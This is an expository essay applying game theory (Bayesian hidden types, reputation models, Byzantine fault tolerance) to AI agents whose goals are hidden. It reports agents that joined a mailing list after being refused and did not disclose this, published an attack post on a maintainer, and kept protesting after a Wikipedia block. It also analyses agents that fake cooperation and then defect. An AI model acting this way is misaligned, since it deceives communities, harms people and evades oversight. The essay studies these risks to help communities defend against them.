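# AI participants with unknown goals: what they change in strategic interaction

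## Games, motives and AI participants

Game theory studies strategic interaction, in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. It developed around people and the firms and states they run, and people can usually guess roughly what other people want. AI agents have begun to take part in these interactions. An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that chooses its own actions over several steps. Such agents edit encyclopedias, send code to volunteer projects and join discussion groups, and the other participants often cannot tell what the agents' goals are.

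On 15 October 2026, an AI agent called Velvet Vale introduced itself on AIR-L, the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers, which about 7,500 people subscribe to for job notices, calls for papers and debate. In *Introduction*, Velvet Vale (2026) claimed to be an "AI identity" that could form opinions and pick projects "without a human scripting every sentence", and promised to stop contributing if the community did not want it. The message did not mention that the association had already turned the agent down in early September, or that it had subscribed anyway through the automatic sign-up and read along for weeks (Kettemann, *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür*). The association removed it within hours, and more than 100 replies followed within two days. The first asked the person who had set up the agent to come forward and explain the purpose. Members knew they were dealing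 with a machine, but not who was behind it or what would happen to the messages it had read.

A list like this is a shared resource. It stays worth reading only while enough members post things worth reading, and any member can take from it, for example by harvesting messages or advertising, without giving anything back. Human members cope partly through rules and partly by guessing what other members want, since most of them want much the same things from the list. They had no similar basis for guessing what Velvet Vale wanted. Explaining exactly how this disadvantages them requires some game theory.

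### Payoffs and equilibria

A game has players, a set of moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. The payoff is a number that ranks outcomes by how much the player wants them, so it already reflects the player's motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field through these preferences, or utilities. Money or prison years become payoffs only once someone has decided how much the player cares about them.

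A player's best response is the move with the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's move is a best response to the others' moves, so no player can gain by switching alone. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each either cooperate or defect. In the table, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

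| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 5 is the temptation payoff, 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, 1 the result of mutual defection, and 0 what a cooperator gets when the other player defects. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore the best response to either move, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, though it leaves both players with 1 when they could have had 3. Any situation of this kind, in which each participant gains by not cooperating yet all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, splits the incentive to defect into greed (here 5 − 3 = 2) and fear (1 − 0 = 1). His definition of a social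 dilemma is a little wider, since it requires only that at least one of the two be positive.

Standard treatments assume that each player knows how the others value the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) makes clear that the single-round game hardly needs this assumption. Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* on average, and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, whatever *p* is. A player who cares only about these payoffs can therefore choose without knowing what a stranger, human or machine, wants.

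In most other games the question matters a lot. The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose five players each have 10 units and can put them into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 2.5 and divides equally. If all five give, each ends with 25, but if one keeps the 10 units while the other four give, that player ends with 30. The AIR-L list works roughly like this, and people who will post only as long as others post need some idea of what the others are trying to do.

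In the trust game, the first player may send any part of a sum to the second. The amount sent triples, and the second player then decides how much, if any, to send back. A purely selfish second player returns nothing, so the first player's decision depends on what the second cares about.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If each gets 4 for the stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting the stag alone, the game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. A hunter does better by hunting stag only if the chance that the partner will do the same is above three quarters. An AI agent willing to hunt stag could therefore fail to secure cooperation because its partner, unable to work out what the agent wanted, put that chance at 60 per cent and hunted hare instead.

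Repetition makes other players' motives matter in the prisoner's dilemma too. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash's comments on a draft of their report already contained the strategy now known as grim, in which a player cooperates until the other defects once, then defects forever. Suppose each round leads to another with probability *d*. Two grim players earn 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*). A player who defects against grim gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is better whenever *d* exceeds one half. This argument fails if both players know which round is the last, because neither has anything to lose by defecting in that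 round, hence nothing to lose in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Most people follow milder versions of grim, and a player who cooperates as long as the others do is called a conditional cooperator.

All of this depends on a threat that works only if the other player cares about the payoffs it would lose, expects to be around later, and can be recognised when it comes back. With an AI agent, any of these conditions may fail, and the other players may have no way of finding out.

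### What can stay hidden

The most basic uncertainty is whether a participant is an AI at all. In March 2026, volunteer editors noticed that a Wikipedia account called TomWikiAssist was producing articles that read like AI text. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account confirmed when challenged that it was an AI agent, but some editors then wondered whether a human prankster was behind it. One of them thought the answer didn't matter, since Wikipedia would proceed in the same way against either. That is reasonable for an editor deciding whether to block an account, but less convincing for anyone deciding whether to rely on one, because a prankster's motives are at least familiar. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, cites an estimate that AI generated about 16 per cent of the internet but only around 5 per cent of Reddit and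 Wikipedia, and partly credits volunteer moderators for the difference. Such estimates include only text that people or software recognised as AI-generated.

People may know that a participant is an AI without knowing whose instructions it follows. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. In February 2026, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library (Willison, 2026). The volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh turned it down, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The principal later came forward anonymously and claimed to have neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. By this account, supervision had consisted of messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, gives a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, 20 per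 cent that the principal directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI. These are the target's own estimates, but he had studied the evidence more closely than anyone and still could not rule out any of the three. The Wikipedia editors could not establish who was directing TomWikiAssist either. When they asked whether its owner had told it to edit, the agent complained on its blog that this was "a question about agency" and not one of policy, Gizmodo reported.

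An agent may also have goals left by training that even its principal does not know about. The matplotlib agent's principal claimed not to know why it had written the attack. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down, but also not to be an asshole, and Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The agent was also invited to edit the file, so it may have written some of the lines itself. Such surprises have a general explanation, according to an essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Earlier autonomous systems followed a known set of rules, whereas agents built on language models run on computations that are hard to observe and can produce different outputs from the same input. Even complete and honest instructions are therefore not enough to establish what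 an agent will do.

An agent has an opaque objective when the other participants cannot observe its goal and cannot safely infer it from what the agent states. A secretive principal can cause this, and so can training that nobody fully understands. Disclosure, which means telling participants which of the others are AI, does not reveal the objective in either case. Velvet Vale's introduction was frank about which participant was AI, but the subscribers still did not know what the agent was for.

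### Non-human ethics

An agent can differ from the people around it in what it considers fair or allowed, as well as in its goals. After being blocked, TomWikiAssist called the block fair, but it also wrote a conduct complaint under Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, as though the editors owed it the courtesy they owe one another. The editors responded by barring it from posting even on its own talk page.

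Non-human ethics here means stable patterns in what an agent treats as permitted, owed or valuable that differ from those of the people around it. The term describes conduct, whether or not the agent has experiences. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) similarly distinguishes what machines observably do from the intentions or moral commitments that people read into it. Stability is the hardest condition to meet, because the pattern must recur when the wording and circumstances change. A single complaint from one agent is not enough, and is quite possibly modelled on the thousands of human complaints in its training text. The definition also includes agents that are consistently more scrupulous than their human partners.

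### What the analysis borrows from people

The mathematics of game theory mostly applies to any participant, human or not, because payoffs can encode even a very strange goal without changing the definition of equilibrium. Clifton warns, though, that some AI systems may run on a tangle of rules of thumb that no utility function captures well, which could also be said of people. But the theory can't predict anything until someone specifies the payoffs, and people do this largely by consulting their own motives. The political scientist John Orbell and the psychologist Robyn Dawes ran experiments in which people could decline to play a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their conclusion that players who expected cooperation based this on their own readiness to cooperate, not on any insight into their partner. This method works fairly well among humans because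 they have similar needs. They get hungry and tired, want money and company, and care what others think of them. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) observe that behavioural research has mostly studied people dealing with people, so the method has rarely been seriously tested.

Guilt can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With the payoffs in the table, if exploiting a cooperator makes a player feel guilt worth 3 units, the temptation payoff drops from 5 to 2 and cooperation becomes the best response to cooperation. Any guilt worth more than 2 units has this effect. People who count on a stranger's decency are in practice counting on a deterrent like this, and they cannot tell whether an AI agent has one. The matplotlib agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online afterwards. Kettemann remarked of Velvet Vale's assurances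 that a promise presupposes someone who can keep it.

It is just as easy to assume that a participant fears punishment. Bans, fines and ostracism work by taking away something the offender wants. The block stopped TomWikiAssist from editing Wikipedia, but the agent went on to write about the affair on a blog and on a social network for AI agents. Nobody can say whether it had lost anything it valued. The principal is the party with something to lose, but in the matplotlib case the principal stayed anonymous.

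A human player also has one body, which needs sleep and can attend to only so much at once. The Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed tighter rules on AI text, complained in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". One body also normally means one reputation. Strategies like grim depend on this, because a player must recognise an earlier defector to punish them. SciTechDaily's *The AI Threat You’ll Never See Coming Is Already Talking to You* (2026) summarises a warning in the journal *Science* that a single operator can now run many AI personas and keep them consistent across thousands of profiles, even as individual accounts come and go. The researchers say that swarms on that scale have not fully arrived. But even a small swarm would distort the payoffs in a public goods game if three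 of the five players were secretly the same party. Han and colleagues point out that existing models typically treat artificial agents as independent of one another, although one company or interest group may own many of them.

People never fitted these assumptions perfectly either. Some feel little guilt, and fraudsters ran multiple accounts long before language models. With AI agents, the assumptions fail more often, someone can more easily make them fail deliberately, and the other players get less warning.

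### Five views of what to do

Researchers disagree about how much new thinking AI agents with unknown goals call for. The most conservative treat such an agent as one more player with private information, which the theory of Bayesian games already handles by giving each possible goal a probability and revising the probabilities as the agent acts. More pessimistic researchers distrust any such probabilities and want rules that hold up whatever the agent does. Others note that software can be copied and recorded, and would run a copy of the agent beforehand to see what it would do, then pay to check afterwards what it did. A fourth group would bargain with AI agents, on the view that they will keep an agreement if its terms serve their goals well enough. A fifth group thinks the main change is in how people behave, because they tend to cooperate less with a partner once they believe it is a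 machine, whatever its goals.

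## The view that an unknown AI is one more hidden type

Game theorists had a method for analysing players with unknown goals long before today's AI agents. The most conservative of the five views holds that this method still works, because an AI agent's goals are private information, much like a rival firm's costs. On this view, anyone who thinks AI agents need a new theory should first show where the existing one fails.

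### Harsanyi's lottery

The method goes back to Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), which considers two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm thinks it believes, and so on without end. Harsanyi blamed this regress for slow progress in the theory of such games.

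Harsanyi's solution was to imagine a lottery before the game starts. Nature, a fictitious player with no interests of its own, draws a type for each real player. A type is everything private about a player that affects its choices, including what it wants, what it can do and what it believes about the others. Each player learns only its own type. A prior is the set of probabilities that a player gives to the others' possible types before seeing any behaviour. Harsanyi assumed a common prior, meaning that all players know the odds of the lottery and take their priors from them. Ordinary game theory can then analyse the game, because the players know the rules completely and lack only the result of the draw, like card players who know the deck but not each other's hands.

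Harsanyi also pictured each player as someone drawn at random from a hypothetical population of different types. This suits AI agents rather well, because the agent in a software project comes from a real population, made up of a fairly small number of language models and a much larger number of instructions and principals. In principle, someone could count how many members of that population behave badly.

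Hidden types can also represent unknown abilities. Suppose people don't know whether an agent can run fifty accounts at once. They can treat every type as having that option, but assign the types that can't run fifty accounts a payoff so low that they never choose it. Harsanyi used this method to turn uncertainty about a player's options into uncertainty about its payoffs.

The solution to such a game is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A strategy here is a complete plan, which names a move for every type the player might turn out to be. The plans form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if every type of every player gets the highest expected payoff it can, given the other players' plans and the probabilities it assigns to their types once it knows its own. With two players, a player of type *t* picks the move *a* that maximises

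Σ Pr(*s* | *t*) × *u*(*a*, *b*(*s*), *t*),

where the sum runs over the partner's possible types *s*, *b*(*s*) is the move that the partner's plan names for type *s*, and *u* is the player's payoff. If each player has only one possible type, this is just a Nash equilibrium.

The definition doesn't require a type to resemble a person. An agent that wants as many semicolons as possible in a charting library is a valid type, provided someone thinks to include it.

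### How much trust is enough

A person plays the prisoner's dilemma, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against an AI agent that is one of two types. With probability *p*, the agent plays grim, the strictest form of conditional cooperation. Otherwise it always defects. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.9.

The person has two plans worth considering. One is to cooperate first, then keep cooperating if the agent cooperated and defect from then on if it did not. The other is to defect in every round. A payoff of 1 in every round adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 on average, which gives the following expected totals.

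| | Agent is a conditional cooperator | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, then reciprocate** | 3 × 10 = 30 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| **Always defect** | 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 | 1 × 10 = 10 |

Reciprocating is worth 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 + 21*p*. Constant defection is worth 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 4*p*. Reciprocating is better when 9 + 21*p* > 10 + 4*p*, or 17*p* > 1. The person should therefore cooperate if the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator exceeds 1/17, about 6 per cent.

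If the game continues with probability 0.6 instead, a payoff of 1 per round adds up to only 2.5. Reciprocating is now worth 7.5*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) and constant defection 6.5*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*), so reciprocating is better only if *p* is above 50 per cent. For any continuation probability *d* above one half, the threshold is (1 − *d*)/(3*d* − 1), which falls to about half a per cent at *d* = 0.99. A volunteer maintainer dealing with an agent that may never come back faces a low *d*, and has good reason to ask for much more reassurance.

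No third plan does better in this example. The agent's opening move reveals its type, and a grim player never cooperates again after a person defects even once.

The calculation is attractive because someone facing an agent with an opaque objective doesn't need to know what it wants or why. They need only a rough estimate of the chance that it reciprocates, since 10 per cent and 90 per cent lead to the same decision when the game is likely to continue. On these numbers, refusing to cooperate without full transparency would mean losing considerable gains.

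### When doubt about motives helps

If everyone knows which round is the last, and everyone knows that both players care only about the payoffs, cooperation unravels from the last round back to the first. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt about one player's motives can prevent this. In its model, the column player assigns a small probability to the row player being a type that can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Otherwise, the row player is an ordinary selfish player.

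If the payoffs are rescaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, the temptation payoff is 2 and a cooperator who meets a defector gets −0.5. Suppose Column gives probability *q* to the tit-for-tat type and *n* rounds remain. If a selfish Row defects against a cooperating Column, Column knows that Row isn't the tit-for-tat type. Both then defect until the end, so Row earns at most 2 now and nothing afterwards.

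Row can instead imitate tit-for-tat. Column can always secure roughly *qn* by cooperating until Row first defects, because this earns 1 a round against a real tit-for-tat player and loses at most 0.5 in total against anyone else. If Row copies tit-for-tat, Row's total payoff never falls more than 2.5 below Column's. Allowing for possible losses along the way, Kreps and colleagues showed that cooperating now leaves Row with at least *q*(*n* − 2) − 4, which exceeds 2 whenever *n* is greater than 2 + 6/*q*. So if Column thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player, a selfish Row will behave exactly like one as long as more than 62 rounds remain.

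Column has good reason to cooperate too. In any equilibrium that the players could not both improve on, neither defects until about 60 rounds before the end, however long the game is. In a game of 1,000 rounds, both would therefore cooperate for more than 900, whereas they would never cooperate if Column were certain that Row was selfish. The real figure should be higher, since Kreps and colleagues call their bounds loose and describe one case in which they would expect defection only in the last round.

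Even if Column knows that Row is selfish, Row still imitates tit-for-tat when Row isn't sure that Column knows, and Column does best by pretending to be fooled.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), Andreoni and Miller tested the model on human subjects by varying whether players could build a reputation and how likely they thought their opponent was to be altruistic or irrational. The responses strongly supported the model's prediction. This is very encouraging for someone who holds the hidden-type view, because the hidden motives that were expected to be a problem sustained cooperation.

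However, the result depends on the kind of doubt. A tit-for-tat type is committed to a pattern of play across rounds. Kreps and colleagues also considered doubt about the payoffs of a single round, where a player might enjoy mutual cooperation more than exploiting someone. If both players have this doubt about each other, they can cooperate until near the end, though they can also fail to. If only one of them has it, both defect throughout. Doubt about an AI agent could easily be one-sided, because the agent's motives are obscure and people's are fairly easy to guess. People would then have to suspect the agent of being a strict reciprocator for cooperation to occur, because suspecting that it might be kind would not be enough.

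The 1982 model also doesn't explain where the suspicion comes from. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* explains it with an evolutionary model that includes rational players and produces the doubt that Kreps and colleagues had assumed. That gives people some grounds for suspecting each other of being reciprocators, but it doesn't help with software shaped by training. The equivalent evidence for software would have to come from records of how such agents have behaved.

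### Imitation and what it conceals

In the early rounds of the 1982 game, the selfish Row and the tit-for-tat Row act alike, which is called pooling. In a pooling equilibrium, different types choose the same moves. The semicolon-loving agent and the helpful one, for example, might both submit tidy code for months, leaving a maintainer no better able to tell which is which. In a separating equilibrium, different types choose different moves, so anyone watching can tell them apart.

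Under Bayes' rule, an observer learns nothing about an agent's type from an action that every type was equally likely to take. The updated probability of a type is its prior probability times the probability that this type would have acted as observed, divided by the sum of the same product over all types. If a friendly and a hostile agent are both certain to cooperate, an observer who gave the friendly type probability *p* updates to *p*/(*p* + 1 − *p*), which equals *p*. The probability is still *p* after a hundred rounds of such cooperation.

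A move separates types if one of them would not find it worth copying. A software project might ask newcomers for *n* useful contributions before letting them change the code directly. An honest newcomer likes doing the work. For a hostile one, each contribution takes effort *c* and access is worth *V*, so it imitates the honest newcomer whenever *V* is greater than *nc*. If *V* is 100 and *c* is 2, asking for 40 contributions lets everyone through, while asking for 60 keeps hostile newcomers out. This works tolerably well with people because contributing takes them effort. An AI agent can produce contributions day and night with almost no effort, so *c* is close to zero and no practical *n* separates the types.

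A hostile agent that keeps up a good imitation does good work, so pooling is not a disaster for the project while it lasts. The 1982 result depends on such imitation. The danger is that the imitation will stop. Row's reason to imitate fades as a known last round approaches, so Column can at least anticipate this, but an agent with an opaque objective may be waiting for an opportunity whose timing nobody else can predict.

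### From beliefs to algorithms

Computer scientists have built programs that use Harsanyi's types. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, survey methods for modelling other agents and call this one type-based reasoning. The program starts with a list of types and a prior over them. Each type gives the probability of every action after any history of play. After each action, the program updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans a best response to the new mixture of types. The types can come from an expert, earlier encounters or recorded data, and they can be black boxes as long as they produce probabilities. If the partner's true type or something close to it is on the list, a few observations are often enough to find it.

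This suits ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to work with teammates it has never met, without a shared plan or protocol. In *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) had in mind agents built on different technologies that meet knowing nothing about each other, and they treated a human partner as one more special case. Their algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), combines Bayesian updating over a list of types with planning several moves ahead.

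Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA at a science exhibition in London in 2012, where 186 visitors played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each visitor faced either a bot running HBA or a bot running a learning algorithm that had no list of types. HBA earned about as much as the other algorithm, but the combined earnings of bot and human were significantly higher with HBA. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy explain that the bot influenced what people believed about it until both sides were cooperating. The players averaged about 17 years of age and were on a day out, so the size of the effect should be treated with caution. Still, the experiment applied Harsanyi's theory to play between a machine and people who knew nothing of each other's goals.

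Other methods try to work out what the partner wants by assuming that it maximises an unknown utility function and finding the function that best explains its actions. One program covered in the survey, by Hindriks and Tykhonov, treats a negotiator's utility as a weighted sum over the issues being negotiated and updates its beliefs about the weights after every bid. Another, by Gal and colleagues, describes human players' utilities as a mixture of social concerns such as fairness and total welfare. According to the essay *Multi-Agent Systems*, programs that allow for altruism and selfishness do better in negotiations with people than standard equilibrium strategies. But the programmers knew roughly which traits to look for because they are people themselves. Nobody has a comparable list for AI agents, and an agent that runs on a jumble of habits may not be maximising anything.

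A program can also choose actions that make its partner reveal its type, and type-based methods can weigh the value of that information against the drawbacks of getting it. Albrecht and Stone warn that exploratory moves may change the partner's behaviour. For example, a grim player will never cooperate again after a single exploratory defection.

### When the true type is missing

The most serious objection is that this approach works only if the AI's true type is on the list. Albrecht and Stone cite a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer, which guarantees that a player's predictions eventually become as accurate as one likes if the player's beliefs give positive probability to everything that can happen. A missing type breaks this condition. Its prior is zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, no evidence can raise it.

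Worse, the program gives no sign that anything is wrong. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the belief that belongs to the absent type is spread over the types on the list. Suppose a person considers two types: friendly agents, which cooperate 90 per cent of the time, and hostile ones, which cooperate 20 per cent of the time. The actual agent fits neither type. It cooperates for 20 rounds and then defects for good. Each cooperative move multiplies the odds in favour of "friendly" by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the person starts from even odds and follows the rules of probability perfectly, the odds after 20 rounds are more than ten trillion to one in favour of "friendly". Each defection then shifts the odds the other way by a factor of only 8, so it takes 15 defections in a row before "hostile" becomes the more likely explanation.

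A milder error occurred in Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's simulations, in which players moved around a grid collecting food, often with help from each other. HBA's list contained only simple fixed rules, such as heading for the nearest food. When a partner was a learning algorithm, HBA often gave high probability to one of these rules. The mistake was fairly harmless because the learning algorithms behaved much like the simple rules.

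AI agents make players more likely to overlook important possibilities. Before February 2026, a maintainer wondering how a rejected contributor might react would have thought of arguing, resubmitting or giving up. He probably would not have considered that an agent might publish a blog post attacking him. Harsanyi's method for handling unknown abilities has the same weakness, because it covers only moves that at least one player thinks another might be able to make.

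The assumption of a common prior is also doubtful. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi distinguished games in which the players' beliefs could all derive from one underlying distribution from games in which they could not. He recommended assuming a common distribution unless there were special reasons not to. An unfamiliar kind of participant seems to be such a reason. People can form similar expectations of each other from a lifetime of interaction, but two members of the AIR-L list who read the same message from Velvet Vale could reasonably put the chance of good faith at 3 per cent and 30 per cent. With a threshold of 6 per cent, the first should defect and the second should cooperate. What the agent expects of them is also unknown.

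The theory can still be used when players have different priors. Harsanyi credits the game theorist Reinhard Selten with a version that treats every possible type as a separate player and works without a common prior, but someone then has to specify what each type believes. Albrecht and Stone report results showing that players with different priors can settle into behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium, even though each responds sensibly to its own beliefs. In some games, players cannot both hold correct beliefs and respond optimally to them.

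The hidden-type view also risks explaining too much. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* drops the assumption that the number of rounds is common knowledge, and shows that a very small departure from it is enough to make cooperation possible. The same departure allows almost any other outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure alone. A theory that can explain nearly any behaviour by assuming the right small doubt can predict little about an agent whose doubts and goals are both unknown.

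### Longer lists and better priors

Defenders of the hidden-type view can reply that the list of types doesn't have to be perfect. In one set of grid simulations, HBA's list contained none of its partners' true types, and it still performed more than twice as well as the rival algorithms, although none of the algorithms completed every task, as all six human volunteers did. Albrecht and Stone describe another grid game in which a program did well with unlisted partners, provided it knew some that were similar enough. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) sets out conditions under which a program can complete its task despite inaccurate types. However, all these simulated partners wanted to collect food or catch prey, and an approximate model of a teammate is much safer than an approximate model of an agent whose aims are entirely unknown.

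The updating can also be repaired. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy replace the usual product of probabilities with a weighted sum in which recent moves count for more, so no type loses all its probability because of a single surprise. With the weights from their experiments, the person in the example above would change their mind after 5 defections instead of 15. They also let the program build new types from observed behaviour. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* adds a statistical test that runs during play and checks whether the listed types are plausible at all, which Bayesian updating can't do by itself. But such a test can only examine past behaviour, so an agent that behaves perfectly at first will pass, even if it later stops.

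Another option is to add a catch-all type that might do anything. Suppose the person in the example assigns 5 per cent to an agent that cooperates or defects at random, and splits the rest equally between friendly and hostile. The catch-all type now becomes more probable than "friendly" after 9 defections. That is an improvement, but because this type predicts even odds of defection in every round, the person still gets no warning of the first one. *Bayesian Games* (Zamir, 2008) covers what is in principle a much more general option, the universal belief space, a mathematical object that contains every coherent set of beliefs about the world, about others' beliefs, and so on. But it is built from a given set of possible states of the world, so it still omits any goal that nobody included in that set.

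*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* reports experiments in which priors had a significant effect on long-run performance. The size of the effect depended on how far ahead the program planned. Automatic methods for choosing priors had consistent effects, so users don't have to guess. People can also use a range instead of a single prior. Someone who thinks the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is between 10 and 60 per cent should cooperate when the continuation probability is 0.9, because the whole range is above the threshold of 1/17. Two people with different estimates in that range should therefore both cooperate. When the continuation probability is 0.6, the threshold falls inside the range, and the method gives no answer.

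The threshold also depends on how much damage the worst type can do. In the example, a person who trusts a constant defector loses one unit. If the payoff from cooperating with a defector is −10 instead of 0, the loss grows to 11 units and the threshold rises from 6 per cent to 41 per cent. If the payoff is −1,000, the threshold is 98 per cent. At that level, careful estimates of what most agents are like hardly affect the decision, which is one reason some researchers prefer to plan for any possible behaviour.

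## The view that one should plan for any behaviour at all

Engineers who connect unreliable computers set a limit on how many might misbehave, assume those machines could do anything, and look for rules under which the others still work as intended. They rarely consider what goals a faulty machine might have. A participant is called Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including the most harmful, whatever its apparent incentives. On this view, people should treat any AI agent with an opaque objective as Byzantine.

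The main attraction is that nobody has to list the agent's possible goals or put probabilities on them. If a rule works whatever three of ten participants do, it works whether those three are hostile, hijacked, buggy or pursuing some arbitrary goal. Two AIR-L subscribers who disagreed about Velvet Vale's good faith could both accept the rule. An agent also can't earn trust through months of good work and then exploit it, because the rule doesn't rely on trust. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) adds that showing a system survives every attack its designers could think of isn't enough, because participants may come up with tactics that no designer foresaw. The paper calls for a proof that covers every strategy open to the participants.

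### Generals and traitors

The approach takes its name from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In its scenario, several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The traitors may do whatever they like, including telling different generals different things.

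Generals who can't sign their messages can tolerate *f* traitors only if there are at least 3*f* + 1 generals in total. Three generals therefore can't tolerate even one traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant claims to have heard "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders. The first lieutenant can't tell which, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who did hear "retreat" has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants by sending each a different order. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, but they cite a rigorous proof of the result.

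Larger groups face the same limit. Suppose nine generals had a method for coping with three traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing three of the nine parts. A single traitor among them would control only three parts, which the method can handle, so three generals could cope with one traitor. Since they can't, no such method exists for nine.

The problem has a solution with four generals and one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of the three reports he now has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, the other two each have two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. To guard against more traitors, the generals repeat the exchange in layers, and the number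 of messages grows quickly. With this method, ten generals guarding against three traitors need 3,609 messages to pass on a single order.

Unforgeable signatures remove the limit. A lieutenant can no longer invent an order from the commander, and a commander who signs two conflicting orders reveals himself as a traitor. But a signature proves only who sent a message. Even the unsigned method assumes that the receiver knows who the sender is, which is hard to justify on a website where one operator can open fifty accounts.

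Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Lamport and colleagues suggest a majority vote, which a few traitors can swing only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. In that case, they argue, neither option could be called bad. Their argument is plausible for generals who see the same battlefield, but less so for a community split over whether to admit an AI agent.

### Selfish participants and arbitrary ones

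Treating every departure from the rules as a fault is too pessimistic if most participants are merely selfish. In a shared backup service, for example, everyone would like to store their own files without storing anyone else's. If all of them count as faulty, a guarantee that holds only when fewer than a third of participants are faulty is useless. Aiyer and colleagues therefore divide participants into three classes. Altruistic participants follow the rules even when that is against their own interests. Rational participants break the rules only when they benefit, and the designer knows what they value. Byzantine participants may do anything, and the definition explicitly includes a participant pursuing an unknown utility function.

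The Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational model, or BAR, guarantees results for all non-Byzantine participants, provided that at most (*n* − 2)/3 of the *n* participants are Byzantine. The rules make honesty worthwhile for rational participants. For example, two contradictory messages signed by the same participant prove that it broke the rules, and participants may refuse to serve anyone who fails to send an expected message. Aiyer and colleagues used these principles to build a backup service that stored 100 megabytes across ten machines in under four minutes and could recover the data after three machines failed.

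An AI agent with an opaque objective is Byzantine by definition, however well it behaves. A group of 20 could accept six such agents if nobody else was faulty, but a forum where they made up half the members would have no guarantee. Under the model, colluders are also Byzantine, and a trusted authority decides who may join. Aiyer and colleagues had in mind co-workers, students in a dormitory and non-profit organisations, and excluded networks that anyone can enter.

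*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) treats collusion more fully. A Nash equilibrium only ensures that no single player gains by deviating. An equilibrium is *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* players can make any of its members better off by deviating together. It is *t*-immune if up to *t* players can do anything at all without making the others worse off. A strategy is (*k*, *t*)-robust if coalitions of up to *k* players have no reason to deviate, whatever *t* other players do.

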